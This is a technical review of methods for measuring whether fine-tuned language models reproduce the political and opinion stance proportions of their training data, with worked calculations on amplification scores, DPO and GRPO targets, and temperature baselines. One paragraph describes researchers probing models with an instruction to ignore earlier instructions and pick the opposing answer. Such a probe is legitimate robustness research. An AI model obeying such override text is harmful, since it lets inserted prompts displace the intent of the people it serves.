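The ensemble's distance of 0.49 on the detailed labels looks nearly as good as one could expect, because the human floor is 0.45, though it would look like a failure without that comparison. Its distance on the broad labels is smaller, at 0.32, but further above the human floor for those labels. The ensemble is 13% of the way from the human floor to the shuffled-label distance on the detailed labels, and about a third of the way on the broad ones. By this measure it does better on the detailed labels, even though its raw distance is larger there.

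Kostikova and colleagues conclude that strong models reproduce human-like patterns of disagreement. The human floor supports this less well than it seems to, because the groups of annotators were tiny. Three annotators can only be split into one against two, and the expected total variation between those groups is the probability that two annotators disagree. If all three drew their labels from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), it would be 0.56. Three models drawing from the same distribution would have an expected distance of only 0.39 from the three annotators, because both groups would have more votes. A perfect ensemble should therefore score well below the human floor, but the ensemble in the study scored above it.

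Convexity also explains some of the ensemble's advantage over single models. The ensemble's distribution is the average of its three members' distributions, so its distance from the humans can't exceed their average distance, which is 0.58 on the detailed labels. It also beat its best member, at 0.57, which convexity doesn't guarantee. But each model put all its probability on one label, and spreading the votes over several labels usually brings a distribution closer to that of divided annotators, even if the models disagree for different reasons than the humans do.

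## Calibration curves and amplification scores

Suppose a model expresses support in 40% of its responses after fine-tuning on a dataset where 60% of the examples express support. Fine-tuning may have moved the model only part of the way from its earlier position, or the model may come out 20 points too low whatever the data contain. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs comparisons at several levels of support in the data. A calibration curve plots the model's share of a stance against the data's share, and a perfect match puts every point on the diagonal.

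One way to get the points on a calibration curve is to build several versions of a dataset with different stance proportions, train a copy of the model on each, and plot one point per copy. The other is to train a single model and plot one point per topic. The second method takes much less compute, but topics differ in more than their stance proportions, including in how the model responded to them before fine-tuning.

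Three numbers summarise the curve. If x is the data's share, y the model's share, and x̄ and ȳ their averages over the points, the line of best fit has

slope b = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)² and intercept a = ȳ − b x̄.

The mean absolute gap is the average of |y − x|. A perfect match has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and a gap of 0. Here are four hypothetical models, each trained at four different shares of support:

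| Model's share of support when the data's is | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Slope | Intercept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway from 0.70 to the data | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| Always 10 points too supportive | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exaggerates the majority | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Ignores the data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

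At a data share of 0.60, the first and third models both support 65% of the time, but the first responds too weakly to its data and the third too strongly. The gap doesn't distinguish the second model from the third, so the slope should be reported with it. If training moves a model a fraction b of the way from a starting share s to the data's share x, then y = (1 − b)s + bx. This line has slope b and meets the diagonal at s. For the first model, s = 0.35/(1 − 0.5) = 0.70.

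A straight line often fits poorly, because shares can't go below 0 or above 1. A model that exaggerates majorities has an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so the slope of a line fitted to it depends on which mixtures the evaluator chose. Evaluators should therefore include the plot with the three numbers.

Sampling error in the model's shares makes the slope less certain without biasing it, but it inflates the gap. With 30 independent responses per point, a perfect model has an expected gap of about 7 points at a share of 0.60. Error in the data's shares biases the slope toward 0. Suppose the topics' true shares have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the evaluator estimates each share from 50 texts, with a standard error of about 7 points. A perfect model's expected slope is then 0.15²/(0.15² + 0.07²), or 0.82. Researchers avoid this bias when they set the mixtures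 themselves.

The horizontal axis of a calibration curve for stances shows the contents of a dataset. The curve doesn't test whether confidence matches accuracy, the usual meaning of "calibration", because a stance has no correct answer to check against. A model's confidence on factual questions could closely match its accuracy even if its slope on stances were 0.5.

### Amplification in image recognition

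This way of comparing shares comes from research on pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a program to recognise what people in photographs were doing and who was doing it. For each activity, they plotted the share of men among the people doing it in the training set against the share in the program's predictions for new photographs. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in the training set but only 16% in the predictions. Among people tuning something, such as an instrument, the share of men rose from 87.8% to 100%.

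They called the increase in the majority gender's share bias amplification. It averaged 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points in those where one gender already had a share above 70%. Only 45.75% of the activities showed any amplification, so the average came from large increases in those activities.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that the original measure mixes up different kinds of amplification and ignores how common each group is overall. It also recommends confidence intervals, because results vary between training runs. *DPA* (2024) reviews these measures and notes that the original fails on balanced datasets. A calibration curve still works on such datasets, since a model that supports 70% of the time on 50/50 data is 20 points above the diagonal.

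Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) controlled the imbalance directly in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They inverted the colours of some images, more often in one class than in the other, and varied the difference. On clothing images, amplification was zero when inversion carried no information about the class and when it determined the class completely, and positive in between. It occurred mainly when the inversion was easier to recognise than the class, because a model that can't recognise the class will predict it from whether the image is inverted.

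This matters for stances because both studies count only the program's top prediction. That is reasonable for photographs, because the person is visible and a program that recognised everyone correctly would reproduce the 33% of men exactly. But an opinion question contains no clue about which side's answer a training example had. The most a model can learn is the proportion of each answer, so its top answer is always the majority's. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a classifier trained only for accuracy on unbalanced labels learns to always predict the majority label.

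### Eleven mixtures, five ways of training

Liu and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind on language models. They took questions from OpinionQA on which two groups of Americans have majority answers on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. They used three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they trained on half of the questions, in 25 rewordings each (the "covered" questions), and tested generalisation on the other half (the "uncovered" questions).

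The mixture proportion p is the share of training examples with the first group's majority answer. The researchers built a corpus for each p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and trained Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every model first went through SFT. Some then had DPO, GRPO or both, in either order, which makes five training paths. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt (here eight), and training makes those that score above their average more likely. The reward favoured the first group's answer with probability p, with a new random draw each time a prompt came up. On the longer paths, the last stage used the mixture being tested and the earlier stages used a balanced corpus.

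To score a model, the researchers took the option number with the highest probability on each question. If n₁ of these top answers match the first group's majority answer and n₂ match the second's, the agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

The amplification score is Agr(p) − p if p is above 0.5 and p − Agr(p) if it is below. It is positive when a model's answers are more imbalanced than its corpus. The published averages cover the eight mixtures from p = 0.1 to 0.9, excluding 0.5. Over these mixtures, a model that always sides with the majority would average +25 points, and one that always splits its answers evenly would average −25.

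The base models' answers can't serve as a starting point for the curve, because all three models chose the first option listed on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, regardless of its content. Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that these answers aren't preferences and leave them out. After SFT on a balanced corpus, agreement on covered questions was between 0.42 and 0.54.

The next table shows the published amplification scores averaged over the nine combinations of model and group pair, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

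| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 (13.2 to 17.3) | −5.0 (−13.2 to 4.9) |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 (13.6 to 18.0) | −6.6 (−17.5 to 4.0) |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 (1.1 to 15.2) | −7.7 (−21.9 to −0.3) |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 (0.2 to 8.4) | −10.3 (−19.7 to −2.4) |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 (−5.7 to 17.6) | −8.8 (−21.3 to −2.3) |

On covered questions, 44 of the 45 scores are positive, and Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the imbalance in its corpus. On uncovered questions, 43 of the 45 are negative, though training can affect a model's answers even when the score is negative. A straight line with slope b through the middle of the plot has an average score of 25(b − 1) points, so a score of −5.0 corresponds to a slope of 0.8. The actual curves are steepest between mixtures of 0.3 and 0.7 and flatten outside that range.

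### What a perfect match would score

The agreement score uses only the top answer, as greedy decoding does. A model that matches a 60/40 mixture perfectly on every question therefore has an agreement score of 1.00 and an amplification score of +40 points.

How much this explains the SFT result depends on how the researchers distributed the answers over the 25 rewordings of each question. They state in the appendix that the first group's answer is the target for a proportion p of the examples, but they give no rule for individual questions. Three arrangements are plausible, and the researchers don't calculate what a perfect match would score under any of them.

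If every question has the same split, such as 15 and 10 at p = 0.6, a model that matches the splits perfectly always sides with the majority, and its amplification score averages +25 points. If the researchers assigned answers to examples at random, the overall minority answer is more common on some questions. At p = 0.6, by the binomial distribution, the overall majority answer has at least 13 of the 25 rewordings on 85% of questions, so a model that has learned each question's own split would have an agreement score of 0.85. If all 25 rewordings of a question have the same answer, a model that has learned them all would have an agreement score equal to p and an amplification score of 0, so only in this case would a positive score show amplification.

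The paper's confidence figures make the last arrangement, in which each question has only one answer throughout the corpus, very unlikely. Confidence is 1 − H/ln k, where k is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, −Σ q ln q. It is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the options are equally likely. A model that had learned a single answer to each question would be almost certain of each answer, as the models were at p = 0 and p = 1, but confidence after SFT on the balanced corpus was below 0.25.

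The paper also gives agreement scores for some of the Llama models after SFT, because a later experiment used them. The last column of this table shows these scores, with mixtures below 0.5 converted to their equivalents above 0.5.

| Majority's share of the corpus | Perfect match, same split everywhere | Perfect match, random assignment | Llama 3.1 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.71 to 0.77 |
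| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | above 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | above 0.99 | 0.94 |
| *Average amplification (points)* | *25* | *20.7* | *13.2 to 15.9* |

SFT scored 13.2 to 17.3 points across all three models, less than a perfect match would score under either of the likely arrangements. The positive scores are therefore not evidence that SFT amplified anything.

The amplification scores aren't evidence of a perfect match either. The actual scores are lower because the models didn't learn every question equally well. Suppose a model trained at p = 0.6 gives the majority's answer an average probability of 0.60, with a standard deviation of 17 points between questions. The majority's answer would then be the model's most probable answer in about 72% of questions, which is Llama's score on the party questions. The same variation at the other mixtures would give an average amplification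 score of roughly 12 to 14 points, depending on the shape of the distribution, and Llama's published score is 13.8. A model with exactly the right average could have produced this result, but so could one that exaggerated the majority and learned more unevenly.

The researchers also tested the models on the rewordings they had trained on, and found the same pattern. This shows that generalising to new wordings doesn't cause the amplification on the covered questions. The test doesn't help with the present problem, because the top answer would exaggerate the majority on the trained rewordings too.

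### The score that uses all the probabilities

Liu and colleagues recognised that the top answer discards information, and repeated the analysis with full distributions. Let d be the average normalised Wasserstein distance between two sets of answer distributions. The second agreement score compares the model M with the real survey answers of the two groups, g₁ and g₂:

Agr = ½ + [d(M, g₂) − d(M, g₁)] / [2 d(g₁, g₂)].

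The measure is 1 if the model is closer to the first group than to the second by the full distance between the groups, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both. Amplification was still positive on covered questions, but it was smaller for all five paths and fell most for SFT. The researchers conclude that using only the top answer doesn't cause the amplification.

This score has a different problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The training examples contain only the groups' majority answers, in proportions p and 1 − p, while the score measures distance to the groups' actual answers, which are more divided. Take a question with two options, where the first group answers 60/40 and the second 40/60. A model trained at p = 0.55 that matches its corpus exactly answers 55/45. Its distance is 0.05 to the first group and 0.15 to the second, and the groups are 0.20 apart, so

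Agr = 0.5 + (0.15 − 0.05)/(2 × 0.20) = 0.75.

The model reproduces its data perfectly and gets an amplification score of +20 points. In general, if the groups' shares on the first option are 0.5 + h and 0.5 − h, a model that matches its data perfectly has an agreement score of 0.5 + (p − 0.5)/(2h), limited to between 0 and 1.

| Groups' answers | Agr at p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | Average amplification (points) |
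|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 75/25 and 25/75 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 |

A perfect match gets a neutral score only if each group is unanimous. According to the paper's appendix, the two parties' answer distributions are similar on many questions, so those questions fall near the first row. In that row, a model that matches a 60/40 corpus and one that always gives the majority answer both score 1.00.

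A simpler measure would settle the question. For each question in the test, it divides the probability that the model gives to the first group's majority answer by the total for both groups' majority answers, then averages these ratios over all the questions. Plotting the average against p gives an ordinary calibration curve, where a perfect match lies on the diagonal whichever way the researchers assigned the answers. They say they will release the stored outputs behind every number in the paper, so others should be able to plot this curve.

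### Where the amplification looks real

The case for amplification is much better for DPO. After SFT and then DPO on balanced data, average confidence was still about 0.7. On a question with two options, that means probabilities of roughly 0.95 and 0.05, so the top answer stands for nearly all of the model's probability. Llama's agreement score after DPO at p = 0.6 on the party questions was 0.75. If its top answers have a probability of 0.95, the total probability on the first group's answers is

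0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725,

which is still about 12 points more than the corpus contains. With four options, the same confidence would mean a probability of about 0.85 on the top answer, and an excess of about 8 points.

The DPO loss gives a reason to expect this. Let r be the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the first group's answer against the second's, relative to the starting model. For a question with mixture p, the average loss is

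−p ln σ(β ln r) − (1 − p) ln σ(−β ln r),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move. This has the same form as the SFT loss for two stances, with σ(β ln r) in place of the model's share, so it is lowest when σ(β ln r) = p. Solving for r gives

r = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The researchers used β = 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power. At p = 0.6, r is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that starts at 50/50 on a question would end at about 98/2 if training reached the minimum. With these settings, DPO's target greatly exaggerates the mixture.

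GRPO's target is even more extreme. If a model gives the first group's answer with probability q, its expected reward is roughly qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). For any p above 0.5 this is highest at q = 1, so a model that maximised its reward would always give the majority's answer. Yet the two paths that end in GRPO had the lowest amplification scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training signal was too weak. When all eight sampled answers are the same, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from them. DPO makes a model confident, so the sampled answers rarely differ in a later GRPO stage. DPO doesn't depend on such differences, which would explain why the order of the two methods matters so much.

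A score near 0 therefore doesn't necessarily indicate fidelity. Models trained with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO average only +4.4 points, so their overall proportions are close to those of the corpus. But their confidence stayed above 0.85 at every mixture. On a question whose training answers were split 60/40, such a model gives nearly all its probability to one side. It approximates the overall proportions by favoring different groups on different questions, which is the distinction between topic and prompt from the first section.

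SFT and DPO have similar scores in the earlier table, at 15.4 and 16.5, but they probably reflect different things. SFT had the lowest confidence near the balanced mixture, so using only its top answer could exaggerate its leaning the most. That also explains why its score fell most when the researchers used full distributions.

The pattern held across three random seeds, in models that had already been instruction-tuned, and when full fine-tuning was used instead of training only a small set of added parameters. It also held when up to five general-knowledge questions were added for every opinion question. All these checks use the agreement score, so they confirm that the score is reproducible but don't establish what it measures.

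### Reasoning and the order of the options

In a second set of runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning in the training examples to support each example's required answer. Average agreement scores now followed the diagonal closely on covered questions, and the researchers say that reasoning mitigates amplification.

Counting top answers may also explain part of this. When a model answers immediately, the more probable option is always the one counted. When it reasons first, greedy decoding follows a single chain, which may reach the minority's answer on some questions even if the majority's is more likely overall. Confidence after reasoning was close to 1 at every mixture, which fits this explanation. Sampling several chains of reasoning per question would show whether the underlying shares had changed.

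A more basic problem is that the models had largely learned which number to give rather than which opinion to express. The researchers reversed the order of the options while keeping the numbers in ascending order, so the answer that had been number 1 came last. In most cases this reversed the curve, and more Democratic training data produced fewer Democratic answers. Replacing the numbers with letters also flattened the curves, though much less after SFT alone than after further training. A model that had learned the opinions would have kept its curve under both changes. Evaluators can avoid the problem by shuffling the options in both the training data and the test.

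### Replacing one mixture with another

In the experiments described so far, the last stage of training started from a balanced model. Liu and colleagues also took eleven SFT models from each family, trained on mixtures ranging from all Republican to all Democratic, and trained each of them again on every mixture. This tests how much of a curve depends on the latest training data and how much on the earlier data.

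After a second round of SFT, very little of the first round's effect remained. All eleven Llama models reached an agreement score of 0.5 at a final mixture between 0.4 and 0.6, wherever they had started, and so did the Qwen and OLMo models. The models retained much more after DPO. A balanced corpus left them close to their initial preferences, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5.

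The formula for r predicts this. At p = 0.5, r is 1, so DPO should leave the odds unchanged, and a balanced dataset will not correct a one-sided model as it would under SFT. Bringing a model that favours one answer by 99 to 1 back to even odds requires an r of 99 in the other direction, which corresponds to an opposing share of about 61%. For a model with odds of 9,999 to 1, the required share is about 72%.

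Some models never reached 0.5 at any mixture:

| Training path | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

With only DPO or only GRPO after SFT, at most two of the eleven failed. GRPO needs varied answers to learn from, which probably explains many of the failures. If a model gives one answer 99.9% of the time, all eight samples agree in about 99% of cases, and in those cases no reward can favour the other answer. The path ending in DPO and then GRPO had the lowest amplification and was the hardest to move. Both results would follow if its final stage changed the model less.

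Models with the same agreement score can also differ in how easily a prompt changes their answers. The researchers added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Llama models whose first SFT stage had been balanced switched answers on 33% of the relevant questions, compared with 7% for models that had a clear preference after SFT and kept it through later training.

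Finally, the researchers had pairs of Llama models with opposite preferences answer general-knowledge, language and maths questions, and trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models inherited a little of the preference, although their training data contained no opinion questions. On covered questions, the Llama models in each pair differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 points, while the models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model family. These smaller models have no mixture proportion to plot on the horizontal axis, because no example in their training data takes a stance.

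## Separating the dataset's effect from what the model already did

Most evaluators have one dataset and one fine-tuned model, so they can't train on eleven mixtures and plot a curve as Liu and colleagues did. They can still measure the model's distance from the dataset's stances before and after training. A small distance after training is little evidence of the dataset's effect if the model was already close, as we saw with the political questions in the first section.

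### The share of the gap closed

The simplest way to combine the two measurements is the share of the gap closed:

1 − (distance after training / distance before training).

It is 1 if the model ends with exactly the dataset's distribution, 0 if it ends as far away as it started, and negative if it ends further away. Model A in the running example has a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.10 from its dataset. That 0.10 can mean very different things, depending on where the model started:

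| Model before training | Distance before | Distance after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 60% |
| (0.38, 0.42, 0.20) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 9% |
| (0.45, 0.35, 0.20) | 0.075 | 0.10 | −33% |

The percentage of the gap closed becomes unstable when the starting gap is small. A model that starts 2 points from its data and ends 1 point away has closed 50% of the gap, and one that ends 3 points away has closed −50%. With 250 independent responses, a share near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points, so both results could easily be noise. When the starting gap is close to what chance would produce, reporting the two distances without the ratio is better.

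Sampling error also biases the ratio when the starting gap is large. Suppose a model starts at a total variation distance of 0.40 and then learns its data perfectly. With 30 responses, its measured distance after training will still average 0.093, so it will appear to have closed only about 77% of the gap.

Overshooting is a different problem, because a distance has no direction. Suppose a dataset with no neutral responses supports a policy 60% of the time, and a model moves from 40% support to 80%. It was 20 points off before training and is 20 points off now, so it has closed 0% of the gap, the same as a model that never moved. For a single stance, a signed version avoids this:

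(share after − share before) / (share in the data − share before).

Here the ratio is (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 2, so the model moved in the right direction but twice as far as it should have.

Picking the topics with the largest gaps and then measuring how much they improve can also overstate the effect of training. Suppose a model's true gap is 10 points on every one of a large number of topics, and each measurement has a standard error of 7 points. The quarter of topics with the largest measured gaps will average about 19 points, with the extra 9 coming from measurement error. If the evaluator measures those topics again with new responses, the average will fall back to about 10, and nearly half the gap will seem to have closed without any training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* chose the groups with the most severe bias for its fine-tuning, although ranking them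 by the lower end of a bootstrap interval gave some protection against this error. An evaluator who selects topics this way should collect a new set of responses from the original model for the "before" figure.

### Two copies of the same model

Even when a before-and-after comparison is accurate, the change it measures may be one that any fine-tuning would have caused, whatever the stances in the data. For example, training on conversational answers might teach a model to give opinions it used to withhold, whichever side the answers take. A stronger design is to train copies of one model on datasets that differ only in stance.

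Suppose a model supports a policy 50% of the time. One copy is fine-tuned on responses that support the policy 80% of the time, and another on responses to the same prompts that support it 20% of the time.

| | Support in the data | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 80% | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| Second copy | 20% | 50% | 55% | −17% |

The datasets differ by 60 points and the trained copies by only 20, so the models picked up a third of the difference in stance. Someone who had trained only the first copy would have missed this and concluded that the model had learned its data well. The copies also average 65% support, which is 15 points above the starting model, although the two datasets average 50%. That shift comes from something the datasets have in common.

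*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* shows how much this design can matter. Its two datasets each had just under 100 examples asking for a favourite team, and only the teams differed. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5 out of 9. The copy trained on coastal teams and the copy trained on Southern teams both often gave 0, so the drop doesn't show that coastal teams in particular made the model more liberal. The original model usually denied having opinions, so both copies may simply have learned to express some.

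Graham and colleagues had right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same economics questions, so either the original GPT-4.1 or the copy trained on balanced answers can serve as the baseline. One of their tests used OpinionQA to measure how much more similar a model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

| Training answers | Difference in similarity | Compared with the original | Compared with the balanced copy |
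|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | +0.047 | | |
| Balanced | +0.034 | −0.013 | |
| Right-leaning | +0.008 | −0.039 | −0.026 |
| Left-leaning | +0.072 | +0.025 | +0.038 |

The right-leaning answers had the larger effect when measured against the original model, but the left-leaning answers did when the baseline was the balanced copy. The balanced copy is the better baseline for the effect of stance because it has also learned the dry style and the subject matter.

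Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller model, and got a stranger result. A judge scored its answers on political topics outside economics from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The original model scored 0.582, the right-trained copy 0.543 and the balanced copy 0.521, so training on balanced answers moved the model further right than training on right-leaning ones. Graham and colleagues suggest that balanced economics data still has right-leaning implications relative to the original model. The balanced copy may instead have learned to give balanced answers, since 0.521 is close to the middle of the scale. When Gemma had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, with no judge involved, the three trained copies ranked in the expected order.

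### Wrong sharpness or wrong order

Jo used another kind of baseline, which corrects the original model's probabilities without any training. A model's answer probabilities can be wrong because they are too concentrated on the top option, or because they favour the wrong option. Changing the temperature can fix the concentration, but it never changes the order of the options. Here are two models compared with the running example's dataset:

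| Answer probabilities | Distance at temperature 1 | Lowest distance at any temperature |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.225 | 0 |
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A temperature of about 2.6 turns the first row into (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The model in the second row gives neutral the highest probability, and no temperature will make support the most likely stance.

Jo fine-tuned Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on 70% of 1,506 OpinionQA questions and used the rest to choose the best saved version and to test it. Jo compared the fine-tuned model with the original model, which was given either one temperature, chosen to minimize the average distance on the training questions, or a separate temperature for each question.

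| | Mean Wasserstein distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 | 23% |
| Fine-tuned model, test questions | 0.13 | 41% |
| Fine-tuned model, training questions | 0.12 | 45% |
| A separate temperature for each question | 0.11 | 50% |

Using a single temperature for all questions removes 0.05 of the distance, so the original model was overconfident overall. Using a separate temperature for each question removes another 0.06, because the model was more overconfident on some questions than on others. The remaining 0.11 comes from options in the wrong order, or in the right order with the wrong relative probabilities. About half of the original error therefore came from how sharply the model concentrated its probabilities.

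Jo concludes that the fine-tuned model beats temperature scaling, but it beats only the version that uses a single temperature. The version with separate temperatures had an unfair advantage because fitting them requires the survey's answers to every question, including the test questions. The fine-tuned model still came within 0.02 of that version on questions it hadn't seen, which is impressive for a small model.

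The single-temperature result is less impressive because it is close to the 0.178 that Suh and colleagues reported for a uniform guess. Their figure averages over demographic groups, so it may not be exactly comparable, but the similarity suggests that the original model's predictions at its best temperature contained little information about these questions.

We can't tell from the averages how fine-tuning got to 0.13. It could have taught the model which answers are popular, or mainly how divided people are on different kinds of question. Fitting a separate temperature for each question to the fine-tuned model as well would help to distinguish these explanations. If its distance stayed near 0.11, training had improved only the sharpness, and if it fell to 0.05, the model had also learned to rank the answers more accurately.

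Some of Jo's other results suggest that a general flattening played a part. After training on OpinionQA, the model's answers to multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, which have one right answer, became more spread out and less often correct on almost all the subjects plotted. Jo also trained on one survey topic at a time and tested on the others. The distance fell in every combination but one, including from COVID to trust in institutions. Jo attributes this to links between the topics, and the largest improvements fit that explanation. But a model that was overconfident everywhere would also improve everywhere if it became less confident. Suh and colleagues also found improvements on topics missing from their training data, which flattening could also explain. Testing the original model on the other topics, at the single temperature that works best for the training topic, would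 show how much of the transfer is flattening.

The 41% describes only the model's choice of option letters, and the improvement also seems to have been confined to them. Jo generated 100 free-form answers to each of eight questions, including ones about the death penalty and universal healthcare, and saw no difference between the original and fine-tuned models. Jo read the answers informally and did not count stances.

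### Open-ended answers

The results were much weaker when the model had to come up with the answers itself. Jo trained the same model on about 870 questions from *Family Feud*, each answered by 100 people, and tested it on about 7,000 others. The OpinionQA training set didn't have many more questions, so a shortage of questions probably doesn't explain the difference.

The first test added up only the probabilities of the answers people had given, such as "umbrella" and "sunglasses". The original model gave these answers almost no probability, and fine-tuning reduced the average total variation distance only from 0.50 to 0.45. Both distances are too low, because leaving out the probability of all other answers limits the distance for a model with no matching answers to 0.5, when it should be 1.

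For the second test, Jo drew 100 answers per question and grouped those with similar meanings. The average distance fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on the test questions, which closes about 9% of the gap, and to 0.60 on the training questions. The original model produced no matching answer on about 30% of questions, and the fine-tuned model on about 20% of test questions. If the distance on that 10% of questions fell from 1 to about 0.63, the original model's average on the questions it could answer, that alone would account for roughly half of the improvement. Much of what the model learned was therefore what an answer looks like, which comes before learning how often people give it.

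Conversational stance data fall between these two tasks. The responses are open-ended, but there are only a few stances, and a model can express each in many ways.

### Is poor fidelity a fixed limit?

Language models are known to be bad at random choices, so they may be unable to answer in given proportions. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether training can fix this. They fine-tuned 12 models, from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters. They used 24 kinds of distribution for training and kept 12 others for testing.

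The experiment compared two forms of training. With soft targets, the model learned from the correct probability of every possible next token, much as Jo's model learned from survey percentages. With sampled targets, it trained only on individual numbers drawn from the distribution, using the ordinary SFT loss. Each prompt appeared with 32 separate draws during training.

Both methods reduced the normalised Wasserstein distance by a median of 50% to 75%. Training on sampled targets used about ten times as many steps, but the two methods were statistically indistinguishable when the number of steps was equal. This is encouraging for fidelity, because an SFT dataset also contains individual responses rather than percentages. The result also matches the theory in the first section.

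Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only one of the 12 original models, the smallest, beat both of its trained versions. In Jo's experiment, by contrast, separate temperatures did slightly better than training. Sharpness therefore wasn't the main problem in this study. The original models must often have assigned higher probabilities to the wrong numbers, which changing the temperature can't correct.

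The percentage of a gap that training closes can be misleading when the starting gap is extreme. In the study, GPT-OSS 20B was asked before training for a number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. It once produced a number of around 10³¹, which gave that prompt a normalised distance of 1.4 × 10²⁸. Almost any later result would have closed about 100% of that gap. Baldelli and colleagues report medians across kinds of distribution, which limits the effect of such outliers. Stance scales have fixed ends, so no single response can distort their results this much.

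Results were mixed when the distribution was only implicit in the task. The researchers asked models to write medical quiz questions with the correct answer placed about equally often at each letter. With soft targets, GPT-OSS's distance from equal shares fell from 0.166 to 0.061, but far fewer of its questions were usable. For Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the distance rose from 0.066 to 0.187. Training also tended to reduce arithmetic accuracy.

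The study makes it unlikely that poor fidelity comes from a general inability to give answers in the right proportions. It does not show whether models can infer those proportions from ordinary data, because its prompts stated the distribution and each came with many draws. A typical fine-tuning prompt has one response and does not mention a 60/20/20 split.

### Correlations in a real corpus

These experiments all used datasets that researchers had built for the purpose. Ceron and colleagues instead studied the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its data and saved copies from several stages of training. They sampled the data, kept the documents that leaned left or right, and had a classifier label each one as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state. Only about 1.6% of the documents sampled from the SFT data leaned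 either way, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones 12 to 1.

To measure the models, they used 239 statements from voting guides in seven European countries. Each statement had six wordings and 12 sets of instructions, with 30 answers to each combination at a temperature of 1, or 2,160 answers per statement. They scored both documents and answers as

(support − oppose) / (support + oppose),

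which runs from −1 to 1, and correlated the two sets of scores across the eight issues.

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | Main pretraining data | 0.88 |
| OLMo 2 base | Later, more filtered pretraining data | 0.91 |
| OLMo 2 after SFT | SFT data | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | DPO data | 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues conclude that models closely mirror the distribution of political content in their data, while noting that a correlation doesn't establish causality. The correlation shows less than "closely mirror" suggests, because it ignores the level and scale of the scores. Suppose a dataset supports three policies 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, and a model supports them 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. The correlation is 1, but the model is 20 points short on the first policy and 10 on the second. In the OLMo results, for example, the base model's stances were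 weak because its answers were inconsistent, and they became much stronger with further training, yet the correlation barely changed.

The formula also leaves out neutral documents. Among the leaning documents in the SFT data, 62% support a liberal society and 1% oppose it, while 12% support environmental protection and almost none oppose it. The two issues score 0.97 and about 1, although support for a liberal society is five times as common. Including neutral documents wouldn't help, because the neutral label also covers documents that never mention the issue.

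The two sets of scores aren't quite on the same scale either. For the models, the researchers gave statements with consistent answers more weight. A model that scores 1 on one statement and 0.2 on another, both in favour of a policy, gets 0.87 for that policy instead of the unweighted average of 0.60. The document scores aren't weighted this way, so the two could differ even if the model matched its data.

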